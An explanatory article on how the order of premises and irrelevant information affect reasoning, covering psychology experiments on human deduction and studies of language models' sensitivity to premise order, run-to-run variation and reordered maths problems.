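# Order Effects and Distraction in Human Reasoning, and Whether Language Models Share Them

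## How reasoning is tested for order effects and distraction

The way a problem is presented can change how well people solve it. An order effect is a change in the answer, or in its accuracy, caused only by the order in which the same information appears. Distraction is caused by distractors, which are pieces of information that aren't needed to solve the problem. Psychologists found both effects in people long before researchers began looking for them in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers judge people and models by the same standard, which is that a sound reasoner gives the same answer to two versions of a problem if they contain the same relevant facts.

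### The invariance standard

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), stated this standard for choices and called it invariance. A person's preference between two options should not depend on how the options are described. Theorists had abandoned some other rules of rational choice because of counter-examples, but they all accepted invariance, and most assumed it without stating it.

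People still break it. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, while only 3% did the reverse. The popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When respondents saw the combined outcomes instead of the separate choices, they always picked the better pair.

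One way to satisfy invariance is to turn every version of a problem into one standard form before judging it. People do something like this effortlessly when they look at objects. A white circle still looks round and white from a sharp angle in dim light. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people do not spontaneously do the same with choices.

Preferences leave some room for argument about what counts as a mistake. A logic puzzle leaves much less, because its facts fix the answer.

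### Four people in order of height

Take a puzzle about four people, in three versions. Each ends with the same question: is Ruth taller than Jack?

| Forward order | Shuffled | Two irrelevant facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth is taller than Omar. | Lena is taller than Jack. | Ruth is taller than Omar. |
| Omar is taller than Lena. | Ruth is taller than Omar. | Omar plays the cello. |
| Lena is taller than Jack. | Omar is taller than Lena. | Omar is taller than Lena. |
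| | | Jack was born in May. |
| | | Lena is taller than Jack. |

Each statement is a premise, which the reasoner must take as given. Forward order means the premises appear in the order a step-by-step proof uses them. For example, Ruth is above Omar, Omar is above Lena, and Lena is above Jack, so Ruth is above Jack.

The answer is "yes" in every version because the premises always leave the same height order. Four people of different heights can be ordered by height in 24 ways. In the forward version, the first premise cuts these to 12, the second to 4 and the third to 1. In the shuffled version, the premises cut them to 12, then 6, then 1. The details about the cello and the birthday rule out no orders.

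Logicians call an inference valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. Reordering the premises or adding new ones therefore cannot make a valid inference invalid. Research on reasoning often uses two valid forms. Suppose a photographer's rule is that if Ruth is the tallest, she stands at the back. Modus ponens ("if p then q; p; therefore q") combines this rule with the fact that Ruth is the tallest to conclude that she stands at the back. Modus tollens ("if p then q; not q; therefore not p") combines the rule with the fact that Ruth does not stand at the back to conclude that she is not the tallest. Concluding that Ruth is the tallest because she stands at the back would be invalid, since the photographer might have put her there for some other reason.

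The three versions may still differ in difficulty. A reader of the forward version can add each person to the end of a single line. In the shuffled version, the reader first gets two unconnected pairs (Lena and Jack, then Ruth and Omar) and has to keep both in mind until the last premise connects them. That takes up working memory, the small store people use to hold and manipulate information.

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or reasoning from a stated standard, such as logic or probability, so an occasional slip on the shuffled version would not count as one. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey of research on models, trace such biases in people to mental shortcuts, limited mental resources and the influence of context. They also distinguish plain failure at a task from performance that looks adequate but is unstable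 under minor changes. Researchers need a second version of the problem to detect this instability.

### How a language model reads and answers

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict what text comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In most models, each token can use information only from the tokens before it, a design called causal attention. The pick is usually a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely token.

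A model can answer the height puzzle with just "yes", or it can first write out the steps that lead to that answer, called a chain of thought. Many recent models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering.

The reasoning setting strongly affects the results. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a puzzle similar to the height puzzle but larger, with between 4 and 1,024 people standing in a line. The prompt lists each neighbouring pair ("James is in front of Andrew") in random order and asks a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. With reasoning off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 77.1% of the original puzzles correctly. It answered 97.7% correctly at low effort and 99.9% at high effort.

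A model could get a perfect score on this test without working through the whole line. The person at the front appears in only one premise, always as the one in front, so anyone who knows that the question is about the two ends can answer from that premise alone. A wrong answer is easier to interpret, because it means the model failed an elementary problem, whatever method it used.

### Two versions of every item

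To find an order effect, researchers usually write two versions of each item in a set and compare the results item by item. This paired design gives two measures, accuracy and agreement. NIST, the US standards institute, defines accuracy as the proportion of correct outputs across the items. Agreement is the share of items that get the same answer in both versions.

Accuracy alone can hide most of what happens. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no puzzles in forward order and again in shuffled order, with these results:

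| | Shuffled: right | Shuffled: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Forward: right** | 60 | 10 |
| **Forward: wrong** | 10 | 20 |

The model gets 70 of the 100 puzzles right in each order, so accuracy alone would show no effect. But shuffling changed 20 answers, ten from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, so agreement is 80%. This can't be worked out from the two scores of 70, which would be the same if no answers had changed, or if 60 had changed and only 40 puzzles were right both times.

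Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, 1,800 pairs of line puzzles, each with an original and an equivalent version. The model scored 70.0% on the originals and 72.0% on the equivalent versions. Between the two, 278 answers went from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right, so correctness changed in about a third of the pairs. A standard statistical test for paired data found no significant difference in accuracy, because it only compares the number of changes in each direction. Besides the change in order, the equivalent versions reworded some premises, turning "Amy is in front of Bob" into "Bob is behind Amy".

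High agreement can also mislead. A model that always answers "yes" agrees with itself perfectly but is right only half the time on a balanced test. Jiang and Zhai correct for this. If a model says "yes" with probability *q* whatever the question, two of its answers will match with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 82% when *q* is 0.9. Their corrected score subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the expected agreement. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no higher than the model's tendency to say "yes" would produce. On eight-person puzzles, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with downloadable weights, agreed with itself 75.3% of the time. But its accuracy was below 60% on both versions, and its corrected agreement, averaged over all puzzle sizes, was zero.

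Pairing is harder with people, who may remember a puzzle they have just solved. Researchers can instead give each version to a different group. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which 217 people read survival rates for two lung-cancer treatments, while 336 others read the same statistics as death rates. In the survival group, 18% preferred radiation to surgery, and a markedly higher share of the death-rate group did. This is good evidence of an average shift. But nobody answered both versions, so we cannot tell from the figures how many individuals would have switched, or whether some switches cancelled out.

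### Sending the same prompt twice

Models also complicate testing because their answers can change when nothing else does. Random sampling is the obvious reason, but answers can vary even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

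The cause is a kind of order effect in arithmetic. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order of addition inside the model depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which varies with other users' traffic. A tiny difference in a sum can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and the text diverges from there. When the researchers made the calculation independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 texts were identical.

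Ordinary services offer no such guarantee. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells users that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, advises testers to run each item several times.

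An order experiment therefore needs a control in which the model gets the identical prompt again. Jiang and Zhai ran one. This is how often two models gave the same answer to a second prompt as to the original:

| Second prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Premises in a new order | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| All premises reworded, order kept | 80.2% | 81.4% |
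| Reworded and in a new order | 79.7% | 81.2% |

Subtracting the noise shown in the top row reduces the share of answers that order appears to affect from 7.4% to 3.8 percentage points for GPT-4.1, and from 8.9% to 2.6 points for GPT-5. Both effects are far smaller than the effect of rewording. The original prompts were already shuffled, so the test compares one random order with another. It doesn't measure how much worse a model does when the premises are not in forward order.

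A third of GPT-5-mini's answers differed between the two versions, but a quarter differed in the control, where the prompt was exactly the same. Subtracting the control rate gives only an estimate of the effect of changing the version, because a model may be less certain about one version than the other, and its answers to that version will then vary more from run to run.

Some experiments use more than two orders and report a flip rate, the share of items on which the answer changes under at least one reordering. More orders give the answer more chances to change at random, so the control needs as many model calls as the test. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026), an audit of models that handle images and text, compared six orders of each item with six repeats of a single order. On one set of medical-image questions, Google's Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed its answer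 on 10% of items when the order varied and on 3% when it did not.

### When order is part of the message

The invariance standard applies only when both versions contain the same relevant facts, and sometimes the order is one of those facts. "She lost her job and started drinking" is a different story from "She started drinking and lost her job", and a listener who assumes the events happened in the order they were told has understood English correctly. Many speakers also put their main point first, so giving an opening remark extra weight can be sensible.

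Test designers can overlook that shuffling the parts of a question may change its meaning. Paruchuri and colleagues set out to shuffle the images in multi-image questions and found that many questions or answer options referred to an image by its position. They excluded 52 of the 70 items in one collection for this reason, but only 5 of the 200 in another.

The order of information can also reveal the answer by accident. An early version of Jiang and Zhai's puzzles began with a list of everyone's names in the same order as the line. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% with that list and 77.3% once the names were shuffled. Using the cue was not irrational, since it was always correct, but the higher score overstated how well the model could reason from the premises.

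Order effects are harder to interpret in questions of judgement than in the height puzzle, where the three premises settle the answer in any order. Someone reading a list of arguments may reasonably assume that the writer put the strongest first. If an experimenter shuffles the list without telling the reader, a changed verdict may reflect that assumption more than a fault in reasoning.

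## How the order of premises affects human deduction

People find puzzles like the shuffled height puzzle harder than the same puzzles in forward order. Psychologists have measured this difference since at least 1982, mostly to test theories of deduction, or how people draw valid conclusions. Reordering the premises doesn't change the logic of a problem, so any change in performance must come from how people take in and combine the premises.

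### Mental models and mental rules

The best-known explanation is mental model theory, which the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and several colleagues developed. A mental model is a mental representation of one situation in which the premises are true. It works rather like a diagram, so if a cup is to the right of a spoon in the premises, it is also to the right of the spoon in the model.

In *Mental Models in Spatial Reasoning*, Knauff, Rauh and colleagues (1998) divide the process into three phases. First, the reader builds a model from the first premise and adds each later premise to it. Once the model is complete, the reader can forget the sentences. Next, the reader inspects the model for a relation that no premise stated, such as Ruth being taller than Jack. Finally, the reader looks for another model that fits the premises but makes this conclusion false. If none exists, the conclusion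 is valid.

All of this happens in working memory, which is small, so problems that require several models should be harder than problems that require one. Order should also matter, because a premise that mentions something already in the model is easy to add, while a premise about two new things can't be connected to it.

The main rival is the theory of mental rules, whose best-known advocate is the psychologist Lance Rips. It holds that people store inference rules in long-term memory and apply them to the premises until they have proved the conclusion. One such rule might be "if x is taller than y, and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z". The premises stay separate in working memory instead of merging into a single picture. The theory's main prediction is that a problem gets harder as its proof gets longer (García-Madruga, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2002, *Mental Models in Deductive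 Reasoning*). Proving that Ruth is taller than Jack takes two applications of the height rule whatever the order of the premises, so the length of the proof gives no reason to expect an order effect.

An experiment described by Knauff and colleagues gives direct evidence that people merge premises. Participants read three premises that allowed more than one arrangement of four objects, then gave a possible relation for each of the three pairs the premises had not mentioned. Answers that were each possible could still contradict one another, and the researchers chose problems where this would happen often if people worked out each answer separately. Yet nearly every correct set of answers fitted a single arrangement.

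People also tend to build the same arrangement first. In another of the team's experiments, 26 people judged whether a relation was possible given two premises. They made errors on 15.0% of the relations that matched the arrangement most people build, compared with 20.8% of other possible relations, and took an average of 5.25 seconds rather than 7.30.

### One row of fruit in three orders

Suppose an apple, a peach, a kiwi and a mango lie in a row from left to right. Three premises, one for each pair of neighbours, are enough to describe the row. Psychologists compare three ways of ordering such premises. In the table, "apple–peach" stands for "the apple is to the left of the peach".

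| Order | Premises as given | In mind after two premises | What the last premise requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | apple–peach, peach–kiwi, kiwi–mango | apple–peach–kiwi | Add the mango on the right |
| Semi-continuous | peach–kiwi, kiwi–mango, apple–peach | peach–kiwi–mango | Add the apple on the left |
| Discontinuous | kiwi–mango, apple–peach, peach–kiwi | kiwi–mango and apple–peach | Join the pairs, putting the second pair on the left |

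Continuous order is the forward order of the height puzzle, and discontinuous order is its shuffled version. After two premises in discontinuous order, the reader has four fruits in two unconnected pairs, whereas the other two orders give only three fruits, already arranged in a single row. Model theorists therefore expect discontinuous order to be the hardest, with the difficulty showing up mainly at the third premise, which connects the pairs. They call the advantage of the other two orders the continuity effect.

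### How large the continuity effect is

Ehrlich and Johnson-Laird (1982) found error rates of 37% for premises in continuous order, 39% in semi-continuous order and 60% in discontinuous order. Knauff and colleagues later tested 36 students on harder material. Their premises described coloured bars using 13 relations, such as "overlaps from the left" and "touches at the right". The students had practised these relations beforehand. Each student solved 12 problems in all three orders.

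| Order | Errors | Time on premise 1 | Time on premise 2 | Time on premise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 39.7% | 13.0 s | 11.2 s | 10.9 s |
| Semi-continuous | 40.1% | 13.6 s | 11.0 s | 14.4 s |
| Discontinuous | 50.0% | 12.4 s | 13.9 s | 19.5 s |

People spent most of the extra time in discontinuous order on the third premise, as model theorists expected. They also took 3.5 seconds longer on the third premise in semi-continuous order than in continuous order, but made barely any more errors. Going back to the front of a row seems to slow people down without making them lose track of the row.

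The effect was larger in an experiment with simpler premises. *Cognitive processes underlying the continuity effect in spatial reasoning* (Nejasmic, Krumnack and colleagues, 2011) used only the relation "left of" and asked people to type the initials of the four objects in the correct order. The 20 students in the analysis got 91.7% of the rows right when the premises were in continuous order, 79.2% in semi-continuous order and 58.5% in discontinuous order. They spent an average of 3.76 seconds on the third premise in continuous order and 8.50 seconds in discontinuous order.

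The students' scores varied much more in discontinuous order (standard deviation 37.3 points) than in continuous order (6.5 points), so nearly everyone did well on the continuous problems while some people got most of the discontinuous ones wrong. The difference between continuous and semi-continuous order was not statistically significant, but a study of 20 people could easily miss a real difference of this size.

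The form of the question matters as well. In *Construction and Revision of Spatial Mental Models under High Task Demand* (2014), Nejasmic, Bucher and colleagues gave each of three groups problems in one order and then asked them to choose between the correct row and its mirror image. This test is much easier, since anyone who remembers which of two fruits was on the left can reject the mirror image, and people chose correctly 97% of the time overall. Reading times still showed a large order effect that accuracy scores alone could have missed. The third premise took an average of 1.89 seconds to read in continuous order, 3.18 in semi-continuous order and 6.39 in discontinuous order.

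### How people join two unconnected pairs

Researchers had generally assumed that people who read "kiwi–mango" and then "apple–peach" keep two separate models until a later premise connects them. Nejasmic and colleagues suspected that people instead guess an order and immediately put all four fruits into one temporary row. People who read from left to right would probably put the second pair to the right of the first, giving kiwi–mango–apple–peach.

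To test this, the researchers gave 21 students problems that began with two unconnected pairs and varied the third premise. It either confirmed the guess ("the mango is to the left of the apple") or contradicted it ("the peach is to the left of the kiwi"), so that anyone who had made the guess would have to rearrange the row. The students got 76.8% of the rows right when the third premise confirmed the guess and 63.7% when it contradicted it. They spent 7.24 seconds on the third premise in the first case and 9.20 seconds in the second. If they had kept the pairs separate, both premises should have been equally easy to use.

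The researchers took this as evidence that people build a single temporary model. They acknowledged that people might instead keep two separate models and imagine one to the left of the other, which would produce much the same results. Either way, people commit to a position before the premises settle it, and have more difficulty when it turns out to be wrong.

Wrong guesses probably explain only part of the extra time people spent on the third premise. Even when they guessed right, they spent nearly twice as long on it as students in the earlier experiment did when the premises were in continuous order. This comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants and the later one used "right of" as well as "left of".

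### Premises that disappear

In all these experiments by Knauff's and Nejasmic's teams, people saw one premise at a time and pressed a key to see the next. They could study each premise for as long as they liked, but then had to remember it. The students Knauff's team tested also had to remember which colour went with which bar, which may help explain why they made so many errors even in continuous order.

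These studies therefore measured the continuity effect in people who couldn't look back at earlier premises. Someone with all three premises on a page could restore the forward order by finding the one that mentions the apple and then the next one that mentions the peach, or could sketch the row on paper. Either method would take some time but remove much of the burden on memory, so the error rates above aren't estimates of how often people go wrong with a printed puzzle.

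Because people rely on memory, the continuity effect is also weaker evidence against mental rules than it first appears. In continuous order, a person using the rule for "left of" can apply it after the second premise, to conclude that the apple is to the left of the kiwi, and again after the third. In discontinuous order, the person can't use the rule until the third premise arrives, and then has to apply it twice. A rule theorist who allows for limited memory would also expect people to be slower on the third premise and to make more errors. The experiment in which people's separate answers fitted one arrangement is harder for a rule theorist to explain.

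### Putting "not q" first

Modus tollens gives a better test because it has only two premises, so people have little to hold in memory. The photographer's rule was that if Ruth is the tallest, she stands at the back. Most people readily apply modus ponens to this rule, but far fewer manage modus tollens, which requires them to infer that Ruth is not the tallest from the fact that she is not standing at the back.

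Rule theorists explain the gap by saying that people have a rule for modus ponens but none for modus tollens. As Oaksford and Chater (2003) describe this view, people have to reach the modus tollens conclusion by a longer route, in which they suppose that Ruth is the tallest, infer that she stands at the back, notice that this contradicts the second premise, and give up the supposition.

Model theorists offer a different explanation. Three situations are compatible with the photographer's rule:

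- Ruth is the tallest and stands at the back.
- Ruth is not the tallest and stands at the back.
- Ruth is not the tallest and does not stand at the back.

To save effort, people at first represent only the situation in which Ruth is the tallest and stands at the back, with at most a mental note that there are other situations. This is enough for modus ponens. But learning that Ruth does not stand at the back eliminates the only situation they have in mind, and many people conclude that nothing follows. They would need to think of the last situation on the list to see the answer.

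Girotto, Mazzocco and Tasso (1997), in *The effect of premise order in conditional reasoning*, derived a new prediction from this. People who read "Ruth does not stand at the back" first start with a model of that fact and have to fit the rule to it, so they should be more likely to think of the situation in which she is neither the tallest nor at the back. The researchers tested this prediction in eight experiments, comparing the usual order with one in which the rule came last.

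| Experiments | What people worked with | Effect of putting the rule last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Modus ponens and modus tollens | More valid conclusions for modus tollens, no change for modus ponens |
| 2 | Two ways of expressing "not q" | Modus tollens improved with both |
| 3 and 4 | Finding the cases compatible with "not q", or judging the conclusion "p" | Improvement |
| 5 and 6 | "p only if q" and "p if and only if q" | None |
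| 7 and 8 | Two common fallacies | None of statistical significance |

In experiment 2, "not q" was either a plain denial (she does not stand at the back) or an incompatible fact (she stands at the front). The improvement was less consistent in experiments 3 and 4 than in the others, since it did not appear in all of these experiments and their replications.

Order made no difference when the rule was worded as "Ruth is the tallest only if she stands at the back." This wording rules out exactly the same situation as the original rule, but it makes people think from the start about her not being at the back, so reading first that she isn't there adds nothing. Order also made no difference to fallacies, such as concluding that Ruth is the tallest because she stands at the back. This helps to exclude the possibility that putting the short premise first merely made people more willing to draw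 conclusions, since they should then have drawn more invalid ones too.

The proof has the same steps in both orders, so a rule theorist would need an extra assumption to explain the effect of order, such as that reading "not q" first prompts people to look for a contradiction. García-Madruga and colleagues count the effect among the results that rule theories fail to predict.

Order also affects conditional reasoning in other ways, which may have different causes. When people judge conclusions drawn from "if" statements, they tend to accept negative conclusions more readily than positive ones. Evans, Handley and Buck (1998) found in *Ordering of information in conditional reasoning* that reversing the premises substantially reduced this bias, as did showing the conclusion before the premises. This reduction is unlikely to explain the improvement in modus tollens. The conclusion of modus tollens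 is normally negative, so a weaker preference for negative conclusions should, if anything, have led people to draw it less often.

The order of the two halves of the rule also matters. *Directionality of conditionals in the context of visual priming* (Bajšanski, Valerjev and Gulan, 2013) compared rules such as "if F is left, then C is right" with "C is right, if F is left". The rule disappeared after 2.5 seconds, while the second premise and the conclusion stayed on the screen until the student answered. Among the 33 students in the analysis, correct judgements of valid modus tollens inferences rose from 83% to 89% when "C is right" came first. Modus ponens judgements took longer in this order (2.02 seconds instead of 1.76), and their accuracy did not change significantly.

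### The order of terms within premises

The order of words inside the premises can also affect which conclusion people draw. Psychologists first studied this with syllogisms, which are arguments built from statements about all, some or none of a group. Consider these two:

- Some of the singers are dentists. All of the dentists are cyclists.
- All of the dentists are singers. Some of the cyclists are dentists.

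Each pair implies that some of the singers are cyclists or, equivalently, that some of the cyclists are singers. People tend to mention the singers first after the first pair and the cyclists first after the second. This is called the figural effect, after the logicians' term "figure" for the arrangement of terms in a syllogism. Both conclusions are correct, so the effect isn't an error.

One explanation from model theorists is that the first pair is easier to join because the dentists come at the end of one premise and the beginning of the next. In the second pair, the reader has to move the dentists into the middle. Rule theorists attribute the effect to the surface form of the sentences.

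Knauff and colleagues tested for the figural effect by giving 24 students spatial problems about three bars, X, Y and Z. When the premises related X to Y and then Y to Z, 44.3% of conclusions began with X. When they related Y to X and then Z to Y, 31.1% did. This difference shows the effect, but most conclusions began with Z in both cases. Error rates were almost the same (16.5% and 15.5%), and the time people spent on the premises did not differ significantly. If the second arrangement requires extra work to bring Y into the middle, neither measure detected it.

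Subtler differences in wording can make a premise easier to add. Suppose a reader knows where the peach is and now has to place the kiwi. Hörnig, Oberauer and Weidenfeld (2005), in *Two principles of premise integration in spatial reasoning*, propose that it helps if the premise locates the new object relative to the known one, and also if it mentions the known one first. "The kiwi is to the right of the peach" meets only the first condition, and "the peach is to the left of the kiwi" meets only the second. "To the right of the peach is the kiwi" meets both.

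Research on syllogisms also provides some evidence against mental model theory. In *Preferred Mental Models in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Todorovikj, Brand and Ragni (2023) asked people to build models of syllogisms. People built correct models with little difficulty, and for most syllogisms they preferred the same models as each other. But these models bore no relation to the conclusions people drew. Being able to build a correct model therefore does not show that someone reasons by inspecting it.

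### Which premise should come first

The best order for premises about a row of fruit is easy to see because each premise shares a fruit with the next, but other problems have no such chain. In *Preferred premise order in propositional reasoning*, Dekeyser, Schroyens and colleagues (2000) considered two features that might guide people's preferences: how much information a premise carries, and whether it refers to something mentioned in another premise.

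One way to measure the information in a premise is to count the possibilities it excludes. If p and q can each be true or false, there are four combinations. "If p then q" excludes one of them (p without q), while "not q" excludes two. By this measure, "not q" is the more informative premise, and people did better at modus tollens when it came first.

Starting with the more definite premise can also reduce the number of models needed. Suppose the premises are "either the cellist or the drummer is late, but not both" and "the cellist is not late". Someone who reads the either-or premise first has to consider two situations until the other premise eliminates one, while someone who starts with the premise about the cellist needs only one throughout. Mackiewicz tested this idea in *Reasoning from promises presented in different orders*, using three-premise problems in which people read the premises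 one at a time on a screen. People were slower and less accurate when the order required several models than when they could keep updating a single one.

In spatial problems, the position of one awkward premise can matter more than the number of models. García-Madruga and colleagues give an example in which the cup is to the right of the spoon, the plate is to the left of the spoon, the knife is in front of the cup and the fork is in front of the plate. Only one layout fits, and in it the fork is to the left of the knife. If the second premise is instead that the plate is to the left of the cup, the plate and the spoon can be in either order. Two layouts then fit, but the fork is to the left of the knife in both. Mental model theory predicts that this version is harder, since the reader has to check two models.

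Van der Henst (1999), in *The mental model theory of spatial reasoning re-examined*, varied the position of the premise that creates the uncertainty, here the one about the spoon. The prediction about its position came from relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's account of communication, in which people attend to information according to how much it tells them and how much effort it takes to process. The two-model problem was easier when this premise came last than when it came first, and with the premise last it was as easy as a one-model problem.

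This counts against the rule that more possible models make a problem harder, and fits better with the idea that people build a model as they read. By the time they learn about the spoon, they have already placed the fork to the left of the knife, so they can answer the question without deciding where the spoon goes.

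## How the order of premises affects language models

People find shuffled premises hard partly because they have to keep unconnected pieces in mind, especially when each premise disappears before the next one arrives. Premise order also strongly affected the language models of 2023, even though a model can draw on the whole prompt while it writes its answer. Some models from 2025 seem far less sensitive to order, but researchers tested them on different problems, and the most careful of these tests did not include the forward order.

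### Proofs in nonsense words

The best-known evidence comes from a team at Google DeepMind. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, and Google's PaLM 2-L and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each problem listed rules in nonsense words, such as "If duve, then dax" and "If feg and tess, then rabe", and facts such as "Alice is duve". The model had to show whether Alice was, for example, "wozz".

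These problems require only modus ponens. From the fact that Alice is duve and the rule "If duve, then dax", the model can infer that Alice is dax, which may allow it to use another rule. The right answer was always yes, so a model could have got full marks by always answering yes. The researchers therefore counted a response as correct only if it contained a complete and valid proof.

They wrote 200 problems for each proof length from 4 to 12 rules, or 1,800 in all. Each problem had 15 versions, which combined five orders of the rules with 0, 5 or 10 distracting rules that the proof doesn't use, for a total of 27,000 prompts.

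The researchers described each order using Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of rules with the forward order. If *C* pairs are in the same order as in the proof and *D* pairs are reversed, tau is (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*). It is 1 for forward order, −1 for the exact reverse, and 0 when half the pairs are reversed. The shuffled height puzzle, for example, gives the third premise of the proof first, then the first, then the second. One of its three pairs is in the right order and two are reversed, so tau is (1 − 2) / 3, or about −0.33.

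This is how often each model produced a valid proof when the proof needed 12 rules and there were no distracting ones:

| Order of the rules | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward (tau = 1) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% |
| tau = 0.5 | 76.0% | 74.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| tau = 0 | 82.0% | 65.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| tau = −0.5 | 84.5% | 59.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
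| Backward (tau = −1) | 84.0% | 57.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best in forward order. Random variation between runs can't explain this, because it would not keep favouring the same order. But the effect depended on the length of the proof. With only four rules, GPT-4-turbo scored about 99% regardless of order.

PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the rules moved further from forward order. GPT-4-turbo did worst when tau was 0.5, the closest of the other four orders to forward order, and it generally did better with backward order than with a random shuffle. Backward order suits a reasoner who starts from the goal, looking first for a rule that would make Alice wozz and then for a rule that would supply what that one requires. Each figure comes from 200 problems, so a gap of a few points between two of the lower rows could be due to chance.

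Chen and colleagues also tested whether the position of the useful rules in the prompt mattered. They gave PaLM 2-L problems with eight useful rules and ten distracting ones, and put the useful rules at the beginning, middle or end. With those rules in forward order, the model scored 68%, 67% and 67%. Shuffling them lowered its score to about 45% in all three positions. The prompts had at most 300 tokens, so this doesn't rule out an effect of position in long documents.

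### Invented facts

The researchers sorted the failed proofs into three kinds: the model wrongly concluded that there was no proof, used a rule that was not in the problem, or used a fact that it had neither been given nor proved. Invented facts were usually the most common error, and they increased most clearly as the order got worse. On 12-rule problems, PaLM 2-L invented facts in 8.5% of its answers when the rules were in forward order and in 30% when they were in backward order.

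Chen and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to apply the rules in the order the prompt lists them. Suppose the next rule is "If fum, then wozz", but nothing so far shows that Alice is fum. A careful reasoner would skip the rule and come back to it later. A model that tries to use it immediately may state the missing fact, that Alice is fum, without support.

Wrong "no proof" answers followed a different pattern. GPT-4-turbo gave them in 10.5% of cases when tau was 0.5, but never when the premises were in backward order.

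### Shuffled rules among distracting ones

Distracting rules made the problems harder in every order. The table below shows the share of valid proofs for 12-rule problems. "Shuffled" is the average of the three orders between forward and backward.

| Distracting rules | GPT-4-turbo, forward | GPT-4-turbo, shuffled | PaLM 2-L, forward | PaLM 2-L, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 80.8% | 88.0% | 66.5% |
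| 5 | 80.5% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 38.2% |
| 10 | 57.5% | 40.0% | 36.5% | 18.2% |

Chen and colleagues concluded that distracting rules amplify the order effect. The figures here support this if the effect is measured as a relative loss in accuracy, but only partly if it is measured as an absolute loss. For GPT-4-turbo, the gap between forward and shuffled order grew from 15.7 points with no distracting rules to 23.3 with five, then shrank to 17.5 with ten. With ten, the model failed so often in forward order that its accuracy had less room to fall. Shuffling reduced the number of proofs it completed by 16% with no distracting rules, 29% with five and 30% with ten. For PaLM 2-L, the reductions were 24%, 40% and 50%.

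### Are models more sensitive than people?

Chen and colleagues also concluded that models are much more susceptible to premise order than people are, especially in problems that require only modus ponens. They relied on earlier research for the human side of this comparison and did not give their own problems to people. That research included the experiments in which Girotto and colleagues found that order made no difference to modus ponens, but those experiments used one rule and one fact, so participants did not have to chain rules together.

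The continuity effect is a closer human parallel. In one early experiment, starting with two unconnected pairs raised people's error rate by 23 percentage points, a larger difference than GPT-4-turbo showed with 12 rules. The comparison is loose because the model could look back at earlier premises and the people could not, but it does not support the view that people are nearly unaffected by premise order.

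### School maths problems

Chen and colleagues tested whether order matters outside logic puzzles using GSM8K, a widely used collection of school maths problems. They chose problems with at least five sentences, kept the final sentence in place and reordered the others, changing the wording slightly where grammar required it. This gave 220 pairs of original and reordered problems, which they called R-GSM.

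| Model | Original order | New order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% |

About three-quarters of the changes were for the worse. The published percentages imply that GPT-4-turbo failed 21 problems that it had solved in the original order, and solved only one that it had previously failed. The other models' changes were less one-sided. Gemini 1.0 Pro, for example, failed 45 problems that it had previously solved and solved 20 that it had previously failed.

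This lopsidedness comes partly from how the researchers chose the new orders. They used a program to try one order after another until a model failed, and if that order left the problem's answer unchanged, they based the rewritten problem on it. R-GSM therefore shows the effect an unfavourable order can have. A randomly chosen order would probably cause a smaller drop.

Some of the rewritten problems are also harder to read. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. He ends up with 240 of them. The new version mentions the lost bills last but still says he lost them on the way home. All four models got this version wrong, and the published model response subtracts the 10 bills at the end, for a total of 290. Mistakes about the order of events made up 45% of GPT-4-turbo's failures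 on problems it had solved in the original order. Assuming that events are reported in sequence is sensible because storytellers usually do report them that way, but a model that assumes this here applies it too broadly.

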